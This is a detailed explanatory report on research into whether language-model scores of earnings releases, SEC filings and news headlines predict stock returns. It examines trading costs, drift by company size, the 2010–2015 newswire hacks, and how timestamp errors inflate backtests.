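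Siano's figure is three times the one Wu and colleagues found, and several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Siano fine-tuned the language model itself to predict returns, whereas Wu and colleagues fitted a formula to fixed embeddings. Siano's model also read more of each release, in overlapping pieces, and predicted a two-day abnormal return. In Siano's study too, the text added information beyond the reported financial results. A prediction based on financial surprises and counts of words and phrases had an R² of 11.8% on the 2021–2023 releases, and adding the language model's output raised it to 17.8%.

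The other study, *Accounting for News* (Wang, Rachev and Fabozzi, 2026), uses a point-in-time model, one whose training text ends before the test period begins. The model has about four billion parameters and was trained on text up to December 2013. The study applies it to 8-K filings from 2014–2023 and any attached press releases, combining filings that a company made on the same day, for a total of 406,233 cases.

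The study first removed the part of each return that was predictable from facts known the day before, such as the company's size and recent returns. A linear formula based on the filing's embedding explained 5.5% of the rest. The formula for each quarter used data from both earlier and later quarters. With only earlier data, the share was 4.7% for 2017–2023, compared with 5.4% for the same years with the first method. When the embeddings were randomly swapped among companies that had filed on the same day, the share dropped to zero. The study did not subtract the earnings surprise, so the 5.5% includes what a release reveals about earnings.

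The model explained 1.7% of the variation from the title alone, 2.5% from the first 256 tokens, and 5.5% when it read up to 2,048 tokens. Wu and colleagues stopped at 512 tokens, so they probably missed part of what the releases contained. Subtracting the average embedding of a company's earlier filings raised the share from 4.6% to 5.5%, which supports the idea that investors react to what is new in a company's language rather than to its usual tone.

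The share also varies with the type of news and the size of the company. It was 11.7% for filings about material agreements and 6.1% for quarterly results, but the model's reading explained none of the price move for changes of officers. The share was 3.3% for the largest third of companies and 5.8% for the smallest third.

The text explains only about 5% of the variation in these price moves, but that part is unusually closely tied to the business. Wang, Rachev and Fabozzi measured the relationship between event-day returns and growth in sales per share over the following year. The part of the return explained by the text accounted for 28% of this relationship. So the model seems to be picking up news about the company's prospects, not only the tone of the announcement.

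### The opening price already contains most of it

Wang, Rachev and Fabozzi also split the event day at the opening price. The table shows how much of the variation in each part the text explains.

| When the SEC received the filing | Previous close to open | Open to close |
|---|---|---|
| Any time | 6.8% | 0.4% |
| Before the open | 10.2% | 0.6% |
| After the close | 4.0% | 0.3% |

Nearly all of the text's explanatory power is for the price move before the open. The text explains only 0.4% of the variation in open-to-close returns, but that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, which is statistically clear and fairly large for a daily return forecast. Whether anyone could profit from it depends on trading costs.

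Wu and colleagues tested this with a simulated trader who opened positions at 9:45 a.m. and closed them at 4 p.m., skipping the first fifteen minutes because the bid-ask spread is wide at the open. The trader bought shares when the surprise and the text score were both positive, sold short when both were negative, and otherwise did not trade. The two signals agreed in 54% of cases. The two sides held equal numbers of shares, with more money in larger companies.

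In the first version, the trader paid the spread when entering a position but exited at the official closing price. The average daily result was −0.04% when the trader ranked the candidates by earnings surprise and −0.07% when ranking them by text score. In the second version, the trader also paid the spread when exiting, and the average losses grew to 0.55% and 0.51% a day, respectively. Adjusting for the market and for the standard return patterns linked to company size and valuation barely changed these figures.

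The first version's result is very close to zero after the cost of entry. This rules out a profit for this trader, but prices could still drift after 9:45 by less than that cost. The test also ends at the close, so it can't detect a drift over the following days.

News articles arrive even later than company releases. *Track or Follow?* (2026) found that, for news items on the web, FinBERT's tone score had a correlation of 0.094 with the share's reaction to the announcement but only 0.004 with its return from the moment the item appeared. The timestamps show why, as 72% of the 2,709 earnings items came out after the SEC had accepted the company's own filing, a median of 32 minutes later.

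### What the same text is worth to someone who has it early

The newswire hacks of 2010–2015 show how much the initial reaction is worth to traders who read the release before the close.

A company usually uploads its earnings release to a newswire several hours before publication. According to *Price Revelation from Insider Trading* (2019), a draft by Pat Akey, Vincent Grégoire and Charles Martineau, hackers could read uploads at Marketwired from the start of 2010 to the end of 2013, at PR Newswire on and off from 2010 to 2012, and at Business Wire for half of 2015. They sold the releases to traders, who sent them "wish lists" of companies. The traders took positions in the afternoon in shares, options and contracts for difference (agreements that pay out the change in a share's price), and closed them after the news was public.

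*Price Revelation from Insider Trades* (2026), a set of lecture slides by the same three researchers, has two examples. On 17 October 2013 the traders bet on Align Technology at less than $46, and it closed at $57.98 the next day. On 23 April 2013 they bet against Edwards Lifesciences at more than $82, and it closed at $64.60 the next day. Each bet earned them millions of dollars.

In August 2015 the SEC charged 32 defendants, of whom 17 were people and 15 were companies or other entities, according to the legal news site JD Supra (2015). A month later two defendants agreed to pay $30 million to settle, according to Orrick's *Traders Who Allegedly Profited from Hacked News Releases Settle With SEC* (2015). The SEC had accused them of making $25 million. By the end of 2019, every person charged outside Ukraine had pleaded guilty or been convicted.

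Because the hackers' access came and went, researchers could compare releases the hackers could read with releases they couldn't. Akey, Grégoire and Martineau (2022), in *Price revelation from insider trading*, found that the traders used both the numbers and the wording. When the hackers had access, overnight returns responded about 15% less to both the earnings surprise and the text. The missing part had already reached the price during the afternoon, through the illegal trades and perhaps through other traders who followed them.

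The slides also cover 724 announcements on which the traders are known to have traded. The traders favoured larger companies with low trading costs, and releases whose numbers and text pointed the same way. This pattern may partly reflect which cases prosecutors found easiest to prove.

Wu and colleagues estimated how well such a trader could pick winners. For the 1,497 days with at least 20 earnings announcements, they checked how many of the ten shares with the highest scores were among that day's ten best performers, and did the same for the ten worst. The hit rate was between 25% and 36% using the surprise or the text score alone, and between 44% and 52% using only shares on which the two signals agreed. The paper's introduction gives 56% for the best ten, but that figure isn't in its results table, so this report uses the table's range.

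Much of the improvement in the hit rate probably comes from picking from a smaller pool. The filter cut the announcements from 111,104 to 60,192, or from about 74 a day to about 40. Ten random picks would contain about 13% of the top ten in a pool of 74 shares, but 25% in a pool of 40. If Wu and colleagues also drew the true top ten from the smaller pool, the hit rate was roughly two to two and a half times chance before the filter and about twice chance after it. Early access to the text and numbers is clearly valuable either way, but the raw percentages overstate the evidence that picks improve when the two agree.

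Wu and colleagues tested whether releases leaked more generally by replacing the announcement-day return with the previous day's return. The earnings surprise was slightly related to it, probably because analysts don't update their forecasts every day, so some of the measured surprise is already known. FinBERT's text score was not, with a coefficient of 0.01 (standard error 0.02), against 0.61 on the announcement day. Leaks were therefore not widespread, but the test is not sensitive enough to detect a scheme like the newswire hacks. Even if the hackers had read one release in six over the whole period and moved 15% of the response to those releases a day earlier, the previous-day coefficient would have risen by only about 0.015, which is less than its standard error.

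### Quarterly reports and larger models

The models in these studies are small, and their output becomes a forecast only after a researcher fits it to past returns. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, asked 13 larger models, eight general and five specialised in finance, to score the expected abnormal return directly, from −1 to +1. Each model was given the management discussion sections of 45,964 quarterly reports (Form 10-Q) from 2001 to 2024.

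They compared the scores with returns on the *effective date*, the first trading day to close after the filing became public, and on the following trading day. For each day they computed the rank correlation among the companies that had filed, then averaged across days. Given only the filing, Qwen3-32B, a general model from Alibaba, had an average rank correlation of 0.071 on the effective date and 0.026 on the following day. All 13 models had positive correlations on the effective date. The Loughran-McDonald word list had a correlation of 0.019.

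These correlations are much weaker than those for earnings releases, where an R² of 4.4% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.21. This is unsurprising because a quarterly report usually follows the earnings release and repeats much of it.

Wang, Ji and colleagues then added each company's *fundamentals*, which were measures such as revenue, profit, debt and cash flow, and their changes over the year, ranked among companies that had filed on the same day. Averaged across the 13 models, this raised the rank correlation by 0.0089 on the effective date and 0.0098 on the following day. Analysts' forecasts brought no such gain. Given only the fundamentals, Qwen3-32B scored 0.060 on the effective date and 0.030 on the following day, when it did slightly better than with the filing alone.

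The following-day result stands out because it would be a real forecast. But Qwen3 came out in 2025 and the oldest of the other models in 2024, so most of the filings are older than the models' training cutoffs. Part of the result could therefore come from what the models memorized in training. To check for this, the researchers replaced company names, ticker symbols, dates and years in the filings with neutral placeholders, but they did so only for Qwen3-32B.

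| What Qwen3-32B received | Effective date | Following day |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | 0.071 | 0.026 |
| Masked filing | 0.062 | 0.021 |
| Filing and fundamentals | 0.076 | 0.039 |
| Masked filing and fundamentals | 0.072 | 0.028 |
| Masked filing and another company's fundamentals | 0.049 | 0.011 |

Swapping in another company's fundamentals lowered both correlations, which suggests that the model combines the numbers with the text. Masking lowered them only a little on the effective date, and Wang, Ji and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't depend on recalling outcomes from names and dates. The evidence is weaker for the following day, because with fundamentals included, masking removed 29% of that day's correlation, compared with 5% on the effective date. The paper doesn't test whether the 29% drop could be due to chance. The masked filings also kept all their other words and figures,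 including product names and exact sales, so a model might still recognise a company.

The same doubt applies to a comparison with simpler methods. On filings from 2013 to 2024, Qwen3-32B reached an effective-date rank correlation of 0.101, against 0.074 for a regression on the text, fundamentals and analysts' forecasts. The researchers stress that Qwen3-32B was not fitted to past returns. But its training text covered most of the test years, while the regression learned only from earlier years.

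## Do prices keep moving in the direction of the score, and can traders profit?

The best-known evidence that a language model can forecast returns after the news is out comes from Lopez-Lira and Tang, whose paper first circulated in April 2023 and appeared in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2026. The October 2025 version covers October 2021 to May 2024, so its results may not describe today's market.

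### How the test works

Lopez-Lira and Tang collected headlines about US-listed companies and matched them with records from RavenPack, a news-data vendor, to get reliable publication times. They kept only headlines that were mainly about the company, and dropped those that merely reported a price move or repeated an event from the previous 90 days. This left 159,137 observations, each pairing a headline with a company and a date, for 4,123 companies. Press releases made up 67.5% of the sample and news articles the rest. About 82% came out overnight (before 9 a.m. or after 4 p.m.).

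The researchers told GPT-4 to act as a financial expert, gave it one headline and the company's name, and asked whether the news was good or bad for the share price in the short term. The model had to answer YES, NO or UNKNOWN and add a one-sentence reason. YES scored +1, UNKNOWN 0 and NO −1.

One example is the headline "Cigna Calls Off Humana Pursuit, Plans Big Stock Buyback". RavenPack's software rated this good for Humana, with a score of 0.65. GPT-4 answered NO, because Humana might lose the premium that a buyer would have paid for its shares. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to give its reason before its answer instead of after, it gave the same answer for 93.5% of 1,000 headlines.

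The simulated trader buys every stock with a positive score and sells short every stock with a negative one, dividing the money equally among the stocks bought and equally among those sold short. For overnight news, the trader enters at the next opening price and exits at that day's close. In the Calder example, that means buying at $54.00 and selling at $54.54. For news during the session, the trader enters at that day's close and exits at the next day's close. On an average day, the trader buys 69 stocks and sells 20 short on overnight news.

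### A large reaction and a small drift

| | Initial reaction | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| **Overnight news** | | |
| Days on which the portfolio gained | 93.3% | 58.1% |
| Average daily return | 3.06% | 0.34% |
| Sharpe ratio before costs | – | 2.97 |
| **News during the session** | | |
| Days on which the portfolio gained | 88.8% | 54.7% |
| Average daily return | 4.44% | 0.50% |
| Sharpe ratio before costs | – | 2.63 |

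Lopez-Lira and Tang give no Sharpe ratio for the initial reaction because nobody could trade on it without early access to the news. For news released during the trading session, they measure this reaction from the previous close to 15 minutes after the release, so it includes price moves from earlier that day.

The 93.3% is the share of days on which the whole portfolio gained, not the share of headlines that GPT-4 got right. Averaging over many companies lets a portfolio gain on most days even when GPT-4 is only modestly accurate. If GPT-4 were right about only 60% of companies, and all price moves were equally large and independent, a portfolio with 69 companies bought and 20 sold short would still gain on about 95% of days. Under the same assumptions, gaining from the drift on 58% of days would require being right about 51% of companies. Real price moves vary in size and are related to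 one another, so these figures only illustrate how much the two measures can differ.

The drift is unlikely to be luck. The overnight test covers 670 trading days, or about 2.7 years, so a Sharpe ratio of 2.97 gives a t-statistic of about 4.8, which remains significant after correcting for a few hundred tests. The same portfolio earned another 0.19% on the second day and no reliable return after that.

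### Where the drift is

Lopez-Lira and Tang divided the companies with overnight news into thirds by market value and measured the return from the open to the close.

| Company size | After good news | After bad news | Long-short return per day | Sharpe ratio before costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest third | +0.06% | −0.70% | 0.73% | 3.09 |
| Middle third | +0.11% | −0.18% | 0.28% | 2.09 |
| Largest third | +0.05% | +0.06% | 0.00% | 0.06 |

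Shares of the largest companies did not drift in the direction of the score, and they rose slightly after bad news. The paper's claim that the effect is not limited to small stocks holds for the middle third of companies by size. When the researchers removed shares priced at $5 or less and companies in the smallest fifth by New York Stock Exchange standards, the strategy still gained over 300% in total before costs, compared with about 700% for the full sample.

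Even so, about four-fifths of the profit on the short side, measured by adding up the returns on each position, came from the smallest third of companies, or roughly six positions a day.

The drift also depends on the headline's topic. The researchers grouped 81,700 overnight headlines that GPT-4 had rated good or bad into topics and measured how far the price moved in the direction of the score for each topic.

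| Topic | Headlines | Initial reaction in the score's direction | Drift in the score's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider stock transactions | 16,790 | 0.71% | 0.26%* |
| Healthcare conferences | 3,066 | 1.04% | 0.34%* |
| Dividends | 6,930 | 0.46% | 0.22%* |
| Other investor conferences | 3,265 | 0.29% | 0.11% |
| Stock offerings | 4,915 | 2.18% | 0.13% |
| Earnings and revenue news | 11,440 | 3.37% | −0.05% |
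| Quarterly earnings reports | 4,439 | 1.25% | −0.03% |
| Clinical trials | 6,357 | 3.09% | −0.11% |
| Executive appointments | 4,572 | 0.29% | −0.04% |
| All 81,700 headlines | 81,700 | 1.30% | 0.09%* |

An asterisk marks drift that differs significantly from zero. The average of 0.09% is lower than the portfolio's 0.34% partly because the portfolio return adds the gains on the long and short sides. The portfolio also has as much money in total in its 20 short positions as in its 69 long ones, and the short positions earned more.

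A typical headline in the largest topic, "Dir Trainor Sells 14700 Of Paymentus Holdings Inc", reports a director's own trade, so the topic does not consist of corporate announcements in the strict sense. It accounted for about 58% of the drift in the sample. The topics that cover companies' own news had an average drift of only about 0.04%. Dividends and healthcare conferences contributed more than 100% of the total drift in these topics, because several of the others had slightly negative drift.

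Earnings and clinical trial announcements had the largest initial price reactions and no drift afterward. Similarly, Wu and colleagues' simulated trader made no money on earnings releases from 9:45 a.m. So for the announcements investors care about most, GPT-4's reading of the headline matched the initial price move but did not predict later ones.

Prices still drifted somewhat in the direction of the score after press releases as a group. A portfolio that traded only on overnight press releases had a Sharpe ratio of 1.96 before costs, compared with 2.23 for one that traded only on news articles.

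Lopez-Lira and Tang argue that the pattern arises because the market prices transparent facts such as earnings at once but is slower with news that requires more thought. This explanation fits insider trades fairly well, since GPT-4's forecasts beat GPT-3.5's by 0.14 percentage points there. It fits dividends poorly, because quarterly dividend headlines are among the simplest, and GPT-3.5 forecast the drift after them almost exactly as well as GPT-4 did.

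The topic labels are also unreliable, because GPT-4o wrote them from samples of the headlines. The paper uses a topic called "Strategic Partnership Announcements" as an example of news that the market prices immediately. But the topic's most typical words are about presenting at Goldman Sachs conferences, and its sample headline announces that the investment firm KKR will speak at one.

An average of zero can also result from opposite movements. Chun He's *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (2026) measures returns from the first open after Dow Jones headlines from 2004 to 2025. After headlines that RavenPack classified as negative earnings news, shares fell a further 0.40% on the first day. After reports of higher earnings, shares rose 0.93% by that open, then fell 0.20% over ten days. A trader who sold short at the open after bad earnings news and bought after good news would have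 gained on the short sales and lost on the purchases.

Chun He also tested how much of the forecast comes from reading the text and how much from knowing the type of event. A simple forecast used the average next-day return after each of RavenPack's 873 event categories, such as an analyst downgrade, over the previous eight years. Its daily rank correlation with returns was 0.033, compared with 0.024 and 0.027 for regressions on embeddings from the language models RoBERTa and Llama 2. A cruder version used 38 broad event groups and a list of ten word pairs, such as "raise" and "cut", to classify news as good or bad. Its correlation was 0.029.

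Adding Llama 2's embeddings to the category forecast raised the correlation from 0.033 to 0.035. So the embeddings contain some information beyond the type of event, but most of the short-term forecast comes from the event type. Analyst downgrades, for example, tend to precede further price falls.

### Do larger models forecast better?

Lopez-Lira and Tang gave the same overnight headlines to eleven other models and conclude that the ability to forecast returns emerges as models grow. GPT-4 had the highest Sharpe ratio in the full sample, but the models' ranking changes when the appendix test excludes the bottom fifth of companies by New York Stock Exchange standards.

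| Model | Sharpe ratio, all companies | Sharpe ratio without small companies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.97 | 2.77 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | 1.54 |
| DistilBART | 1.26 | 2.95 |
| BART-Large | 1.05 | 3.32 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.97 | 1.45 |
| FinBERT | −0.33 | −0.13 |

BART-Large, a 2019 model with about 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), came out ahead of GPT-4, which is probably thousands of times larger. The paper nevertheless describes the two rankings as very similar. Each of these ratios has a standard error of about 0.6, so the test can't distinguish the top three models. It does show that GPT-4's clear lead in drift comes from the smallest companies, whose shares are hardest to trade.

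Larger models interpret headlines more accurately. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both had a 93% hit rate on the initial reaction, compared with 55% for GPT-2 and 53% for GPT-1. But among companies that are easy to trade, once a model interprets headlines well enough, further improvement adds little to the forecast of the drift. A regression on OpenAI's embeddings, refitted every month, also came close to GPT-4, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.53 for overnight news.

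### What costs leave of the profit

The strategy replaces nearly all its positions every day. For every $1 held long and $1 held short, it buys about $1.90 of shares and sells about $1.90 daily. Each basis point of round-trip cost (one purchase and one sale) therefore lowers the daily return by about 1.9 basis points. The first portfolio in the table weights companies equally, and the second puts more money into larger ones.

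| Cost per round trip | 0 bp | 5 bp | 10 bp | 20 bp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal money in each company** | | | | |
| Average daily return | 0.34% | 0.24% | 0.15% | −0.05% |
| Sharpe ratio | 2.97 | 2.13 | 1.29 | −0.39 |
| **More money in larger companies** | | | | |
| Average daily return | 0.05% | −0.04% | −0.13% | −0.32% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.56 | −0.40 | −1.36 | −3.27 |

The first portfolio breaks even at a cost of about 18 bp per round trip and the second at about 3 bp. Large investors have to use the second, because large trades in a small company's shares move the price.

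Whether 18 bp is achievable depends on the shares. Lopez-Lira and Tang point out that their trades take place in the opening and closing auctions, where the exchange matches all orders at a single price. Traders there pay no bid-ask spread, only commissions and the effect of their own orders on the price. That effect is small for large companies, but large companies had no drift. For a small company that has just published bad news, a single order can move the opening price. Lopez-Lira and Tang say that only traders with very low costs, such as professional market makers, could exploit the pattern.

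Trading more slowly barely helps. If the trader moves only a quarter of the way to the new portfolio each day, daily turnover falls from 190% to 46%. With trading costs of 10 bp, this raises the Sharpe ratio only from 1.29 to 1.34, because the trader also misses much of a price drift that lasts two days.

The profit also depends mostly on short selling, which earned 0.26 percentage points of the 0.34% daily return. None of the figures include the cost of borrowing shares, and a trader has to find someone willing to lend them, which is hardest for small companies in trouble. A trader who only bought on good news would have earned 0.08% a day before costs, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.78, and a cost of 10 bp would have turned this into a loss.

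The potential profit is also modest. A trader who could short $100,000 of each of the six small companies a day without moving the price would earn about $4,200 a day at 0.70% each, or roughly $1 million a year, before costs and borrowing fees. That is a lot for an individual but too little to matter to a large fund.

Chun He found the same pattern over 22 years, assuming trading costs of 20 bp for the smallest companies and 10 bp for the rest. With equal money in each company, costs reduced the Sharpe ratio of the Llama 2 portfolio from 4.97 to 1.24. With more money in larger companies, it fell from 1.90 to −0.70. The portfolio based on event categories did better with equal money in each company (2.50 after costs) but also lost money with more in larger companies.

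### Did AI traders remove the drift?

The Sharpe ratio of Lopez-Lira and Tang's overnight strategy fell in every period of their sample.

| Period | Trading days | Sharpe ratio before costs | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 64 | 6.54 | 2.0 |
| 2022 | 251 | 3.68 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 250 | 2.33 | 1.0 |
| January–May 2024 | 105 | 1.22 | 1.5 |

They suggest that investors began to use language models themselves, so prices now absorb the news faster. Their theory has two kinds of trader. *Attentive* traders extract most of the information from a release at once, while *inattentive* ones grasp only part of it and catch up later. Each trader values the share at

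Value = (old value × τ₀ + value implied by the news × τ) ÷ (τ₀ + τ)

Here τ₀ is the trader's confidence in the old value, and τ measures how much the trader gets out of the news.

Suppose that traders valued Calder at $50 before the release, that a perfect reading of the release implies $55, and that τ₀ is 1. An attentive trader with τ = 4 then values Calder at $54, and an inattentive trader with τ = 1 values it at $52.50. If the first price is halfway between them, at $53.25, it later drifts up to $54 as the inattentive traders catch up.

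A language model can forecast this drift only if the value it infers from the release is more accurate than the first price. A weak model that values Calder at $53 would wrongly suggest selling, while a better one that values it at $54 would correctly suggest buying. The theory therefore predicts that a model below some minimum quality is useless to a trader. If all the inattentive traders then adopt the better model, they value Calder at $54 immediately, so the first price is $54 and there is no drift left to forecast.

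The theory is coherent, but the data are only weak evidence about it. The standard error of a Sharpe ratio is about 1 ÷ √(years observed), or about 1.5 for the five months of 2024. The 2024 figure is therefore consistent with a true ratio anywhere from about −2 to 4, a range that includes the ratios for both 2022 and 2023. A straight line fitted to the four figures, weighted toward the longer periods, falls by about 1.8 a year with a standard error of about 0.8. The decline is probably real, but its size is uncertain, and much of the evidence for it comes from the first 64 days.

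The timing also fits the theory only in part. The Sharpe ratio fell from 6.54 to 3.68 between late 2021 and 2022, but OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 until March 2023, so the general public could not have caused this early fall. Lopez-Lira and Tang cite evidence that hedge funds and other asset managers were already using generative AI more in 2022, which could explain some of it.

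Other explanations fit the evidence at least as well. The fall after 2021 could be the latest part of a long decline driven by faster computers, cheaper trading and more competition. Chun He found that the forecasting power of embeddings and of event categories, which require no language model, generally declined between 2004 and 2025. According to Martineau, the drift after earnings surprises among larger companies had vanished by about 2006.

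Market conditions also changed. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (2026) argues that the same news can move prices in opposite directions in different economic conditions, and that a model trained mainly on news from before 2022 will probably do worse afterwards. GPT-4's training text ended in September 2021, so its scores may have become less accurate as conditions changed.

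Publicity is another possible explanation for the decline in profits. Two weeks after the first version of the paper appeared, Brewster (2023) reported in *Fortune* that ChatGPT could predict share price movements. Traders who copied the strategy would have reduced its profits, but this can only explain the decline from 2023 onwards.

GPT-4's training data might also have included some text from after its stated cutoff, which would have helped most in the earliest months. Lopez-Lira and Tang checked this by comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, reasoning that any advantage from leaked text would shrink over time. Instead, GPT-4's lead in forecasting drift grew from about zero in 2021 to 0.09 percentage points in 2023, then fell to 0.04 in 2024. This makes a leak into GPT-4 alone less likely, but the comparison can't detect a leak into both models' training data.

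The ChatGPT outages that Cheng and colleagues studied are better evidence that chatbots influence trading, because their timing was unrelated to general market conditions. They show that some investors follow chatbots, but not that those investors remove the drift. That explanation could be tested with the same headlines. If adoption is the cause, the initial reaction should grow as the drift shrinks, because more of the price move happens at once. An aging model or worse market conditions would not increase the initial reaction.

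### When is news priced in? Evidence up to 2026

Kargarzadeh and colleagues used data from 2023 to 2026, recent enough to check whether prices still move after publication. For all articles with a positive or negative tone, they added up the price moves in the direction of the tone, starting five days before publication. The total reached 0.58% by the close on publication day but had shrunk to 0.20% twenty trading days later.

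Rumours show the pattern most clearly. On the day of a rumour, shares moved 0.36% in its direction. They moved back 0.09% before the next non-rumour report on the same kind of event, and only 0.01% on the day of that report. Shares had no run-up before companies' own releases on press wires, and moved 0.05% in the release's direction on publication day. From the sixth to the twentieth trading day, they moved 0.19% the other way compared with similar shares that had neutral coverage. This estimate is only marginally significant. Kargarzadeh and colleagues suggest that companies oversell their news.

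This comparison with neutral coverage matters because shares in the sample tended to lag the market benchmark whether or not there was news. Small companies with neutral coverage trailed it by 0.92% over the following month, and large ones by 0.34%. In the raw data, shares fell 0.62% between the sixth and twentieth day after good news and 0.63% after bad news, which could be mistaken for a reversal after good news and a continuation after bad news. Both effects disappeared after Kargarzadeh and colleagues subtracted the return of comparable shares with neutral news.

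In a simulation, profits from this background fall could easily have looked like skill. Selling small companies short after good news about product launches and partnerships, and buying after bad news, earned 15.8% a year before costs, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.35. The tone of the news added nothing, since selling short every small company that appeared in the news earned 15.9% with the same Sharpe ratio.

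The same check casts doubt on Lopez-Lira and Tang's claim that investors underreact mainly to bad news. Companies with bad headlines fell 0.26% between the open and the close, but companies whose headlines GPT-4 rated UNKNOWN also fell, by 0.20%. Relative to the unknown group, good news had a larger effect than bad news. Without small companies, the results are closer to the paper's claim: shares fell 0.13% after bad headlines, rose 0.07% after unknown ones and rose 0.12% after good ones. So part of the apparent drift after bad news was probably a general tendency of small companies' shares to fall during the day. This does not affect the long-short return of 0.34%, because a fall common to both sides cancels out. Some of the unknown headlines may have contained bad news that GPT-4 did not recognise.

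Kargarzadeh and colleagues have only closing prices, so they can't separate the overnight jump from the rest of the day's move or test the open-to-close trade. Over the following days and weeks, they found that the remaining drift was small. Over longer periods, a good score can even precede lower returns. *From words to returns*, a study of Japanese companies' annual reports from 2014 to 2023, found this for scores from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

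Attempts to replicate the open-to-close or next-day result have been mixed, and most have a clear weakness. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) found that a one-step better score from Llama 3.3 went with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher, but mainly on headlines from before the model's training cutoff, where it may have remembered the outcome. *CCFinance* (2026) applied an embedding-based version of the design to 996 articles from two Indian publications. The portfolio lost an average of 0.10% a day, with a range of uncertainty from −0.25% to +0.04%. That result covers only 277 trading days and few companies, so it is weak evidence about the much larger US sample. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) found that language models making their own buying and selling decisions earned no reliable return in 2026 beyond their exposure to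 the market.

The most informative recent figures come from Chun He, who split each forecast into a part that reflects the company's usual coverage over the past year and a part that reflects what is new. RoBERTa's training text ended in July 2019, so it can't have memorised anything about 2023–2025. The table shows the rank correlation between the new part of RoBERTa's forecast and the next day's return, measured from open to open. In the table, "micro" means microcaps and "big" means companies above the New York Stock Exchange's median size.

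| Period | All companies | Micro | Small | Big |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2022 | 0.023 | 0.038 | 0.027 | 0.015 |
| 2023–2025 | 0.019 | 0.047 | 0.020 | 0.007 |

In 2023–2025, the forecast was at least as good as before among micro companies but lost more than half its strength among big ones. If investors' use of language models explains this, they have applied the models mainly to the shares that were already cheapest to trade. Event categories also forecast a difference between micro and big companies in how long prices keep moving. Over the whole period, the drift lasted about twenty trading days among micro companies and ended within two days among big ones.

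## How do wrong times and dates inflate a backtest?

The drift that researchers find is usually a few tenths of a percent, while the initial reaction is often several percent. So a backtest that mistakenly captures even a little of the initial reaction will look far better than it should.

Suppose a company's shares close at $100 at 4:00 p.m. on a Tuesday, and the company publishes a strong earnings release five minutes later. The shares open at $106 on Wednesday and close at $107. A language model scores the release +1, so the simulated trader buys. The first regular-session price after the release is Wednesday's open, and buying then and selling at Wednesday's close earns 107 ÷ 106 − 1, or 0.94%. If the researcher's program buys at Tuesday's close instead, it records a 7% gain, but the release was not yet public at that time.

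The effect is similar across a whole portfolio. Lopez-Lira and Tang's strategy earned 0.34% a day on overnight news by entering at the next open. Entering at the previous close would have added the initial reaction of 3.06%, bringing the total to about 3.4% a day. At that rate, $1 would grow to more than $4,500 in a year, so most researchers would realise something was wrong.

Errors in a few timestamps are harder to notice. If the program enters one position in ten at the previous close, the average return rises from 0.34% to about 0.65% a day. Before costs, $1 then grows to about $5 in a year instead of $2.35, which looks excellent but plausible. The same error can also make an unprofitable strategy look profitable. After overnight headlines about earnings and revenue, the average drift in the direction of GPT-4's score was −0.05%, and the initial reaction was 3.37%. If one headline in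 ten were misdated, a researcher would measure a drift of about +0.29%.

In all these examples, the recorded time is too early, so the simulated trader can act on news before anyone has seen it. A recorded time that is too late usually lowers the backtest's returns, because the trader acts after everyone else and misses part of the price move.

### When the database gives only a date

Many databases record the day of an announcement but not the hour. According to a summary of *The Differential Market Reaction to Pre-Open versus Post-Close Earnings Announcements* (Lyle, Rigsby and colleagues, 2021), 48% of US companies that report outside trading hours do so before the open and 52% after the close. A release dated Tuesday could therefore have come out before or after Tuesday's trading, and no single return window suits both cases.

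| Return the researcher measures | Release at 7:00 a.m. Tuesday | Release at 4:05 p.m. Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's close to Tuesday's close | Includes the initial reaction | Ends before the news |
| Tuesday's open to Tuesday's close | Drift only | Ends before the news |
| Tuesday's close to Wednesday's close | Starts after a full day of trading | Includes the initial reaction |
| Wednesday's open to Wednesday's close | Starts a day late | Drift only |

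Only the last window always starts after the news, though it misses the first day's drift when a release comes out in the morning. The third window, which Bisharat and Hean used for all their companies, is the usual source of inflated "next-day" forecasts. If returns match Lopez-Lira and Tang's averages and 52% of releases come after the close, this window would show a profit of about 1.8% a day, more than five times the tradable figure.

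Older research often matched after-hours announcements to the wrong trading day. Berkman and Truong (2009), in *Event Day 0?*, found that companies were making more than 40% of their earnings announcements after hours. Prices and trading volume responded to these announcements one trading day after the date recorded in Compustat and I/B/E/S, databases of company accounts and analysts' forecasts, respectively. A researcher who uses the recorded date will find little reaction that day and may mistake the next day's price move for a successful forecast.

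### What the SEC's times record

The timestamp on a Form 8-K shows precisely when EDGAR accepted it, but this is often later than when the news came out. *Street Earnings Activation Delay* (Bochkay, Markov and colleagues, 2018) covers 67,908 quarterly earnings releases from 2006 to 2015. The 8-K followed the newswire release by a median of 34 minutes and a mean of 353 minutes. The much higher mean suggests that some companies filed far later than the rest.

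A delay matters when it crosses the open or the close, but one from 4:05 to 4:39 p.m. makes no difference to a trader who buys at the next open. If a release comes out at 9:10 a.m. and EDGAR accepts the 8-K at 9:44, a researcher who relies on the SEC's time will treat the 9:40 price as the last one before the news, although that price already reflects the release. The measured reaction will be too small.

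In other cases the acceptance time is too early. According to the SEC's *Webmaster Frequently Asked Questions*, filings often appear on its website one to three minutes after acceptance, and the delay can be much longer when its servers are busy. No timestamp records when a filing first became available there.

The gap between when the SEC accepts a filing and when the public can read it is widest in the evening. According to the SEC's *Determine the Status of My Filing* (2024), most filings sent after 5:30 p.m. get the next business day's date, and EDGAR does not release them until then. A filing accepted at 6 p.m. on Tuesday therefore usually becomes public on Wednesday. A backtest that trades on it on Tuesday evening uses news that other investors did not yet have, unless the company had also issued a press release. The opposite error occurs if a program combines the filing date (Wednesday)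 with the acceptance time (6 p.m.). It will then date the news to Wednesday evening and trade on Thursday, a day late.

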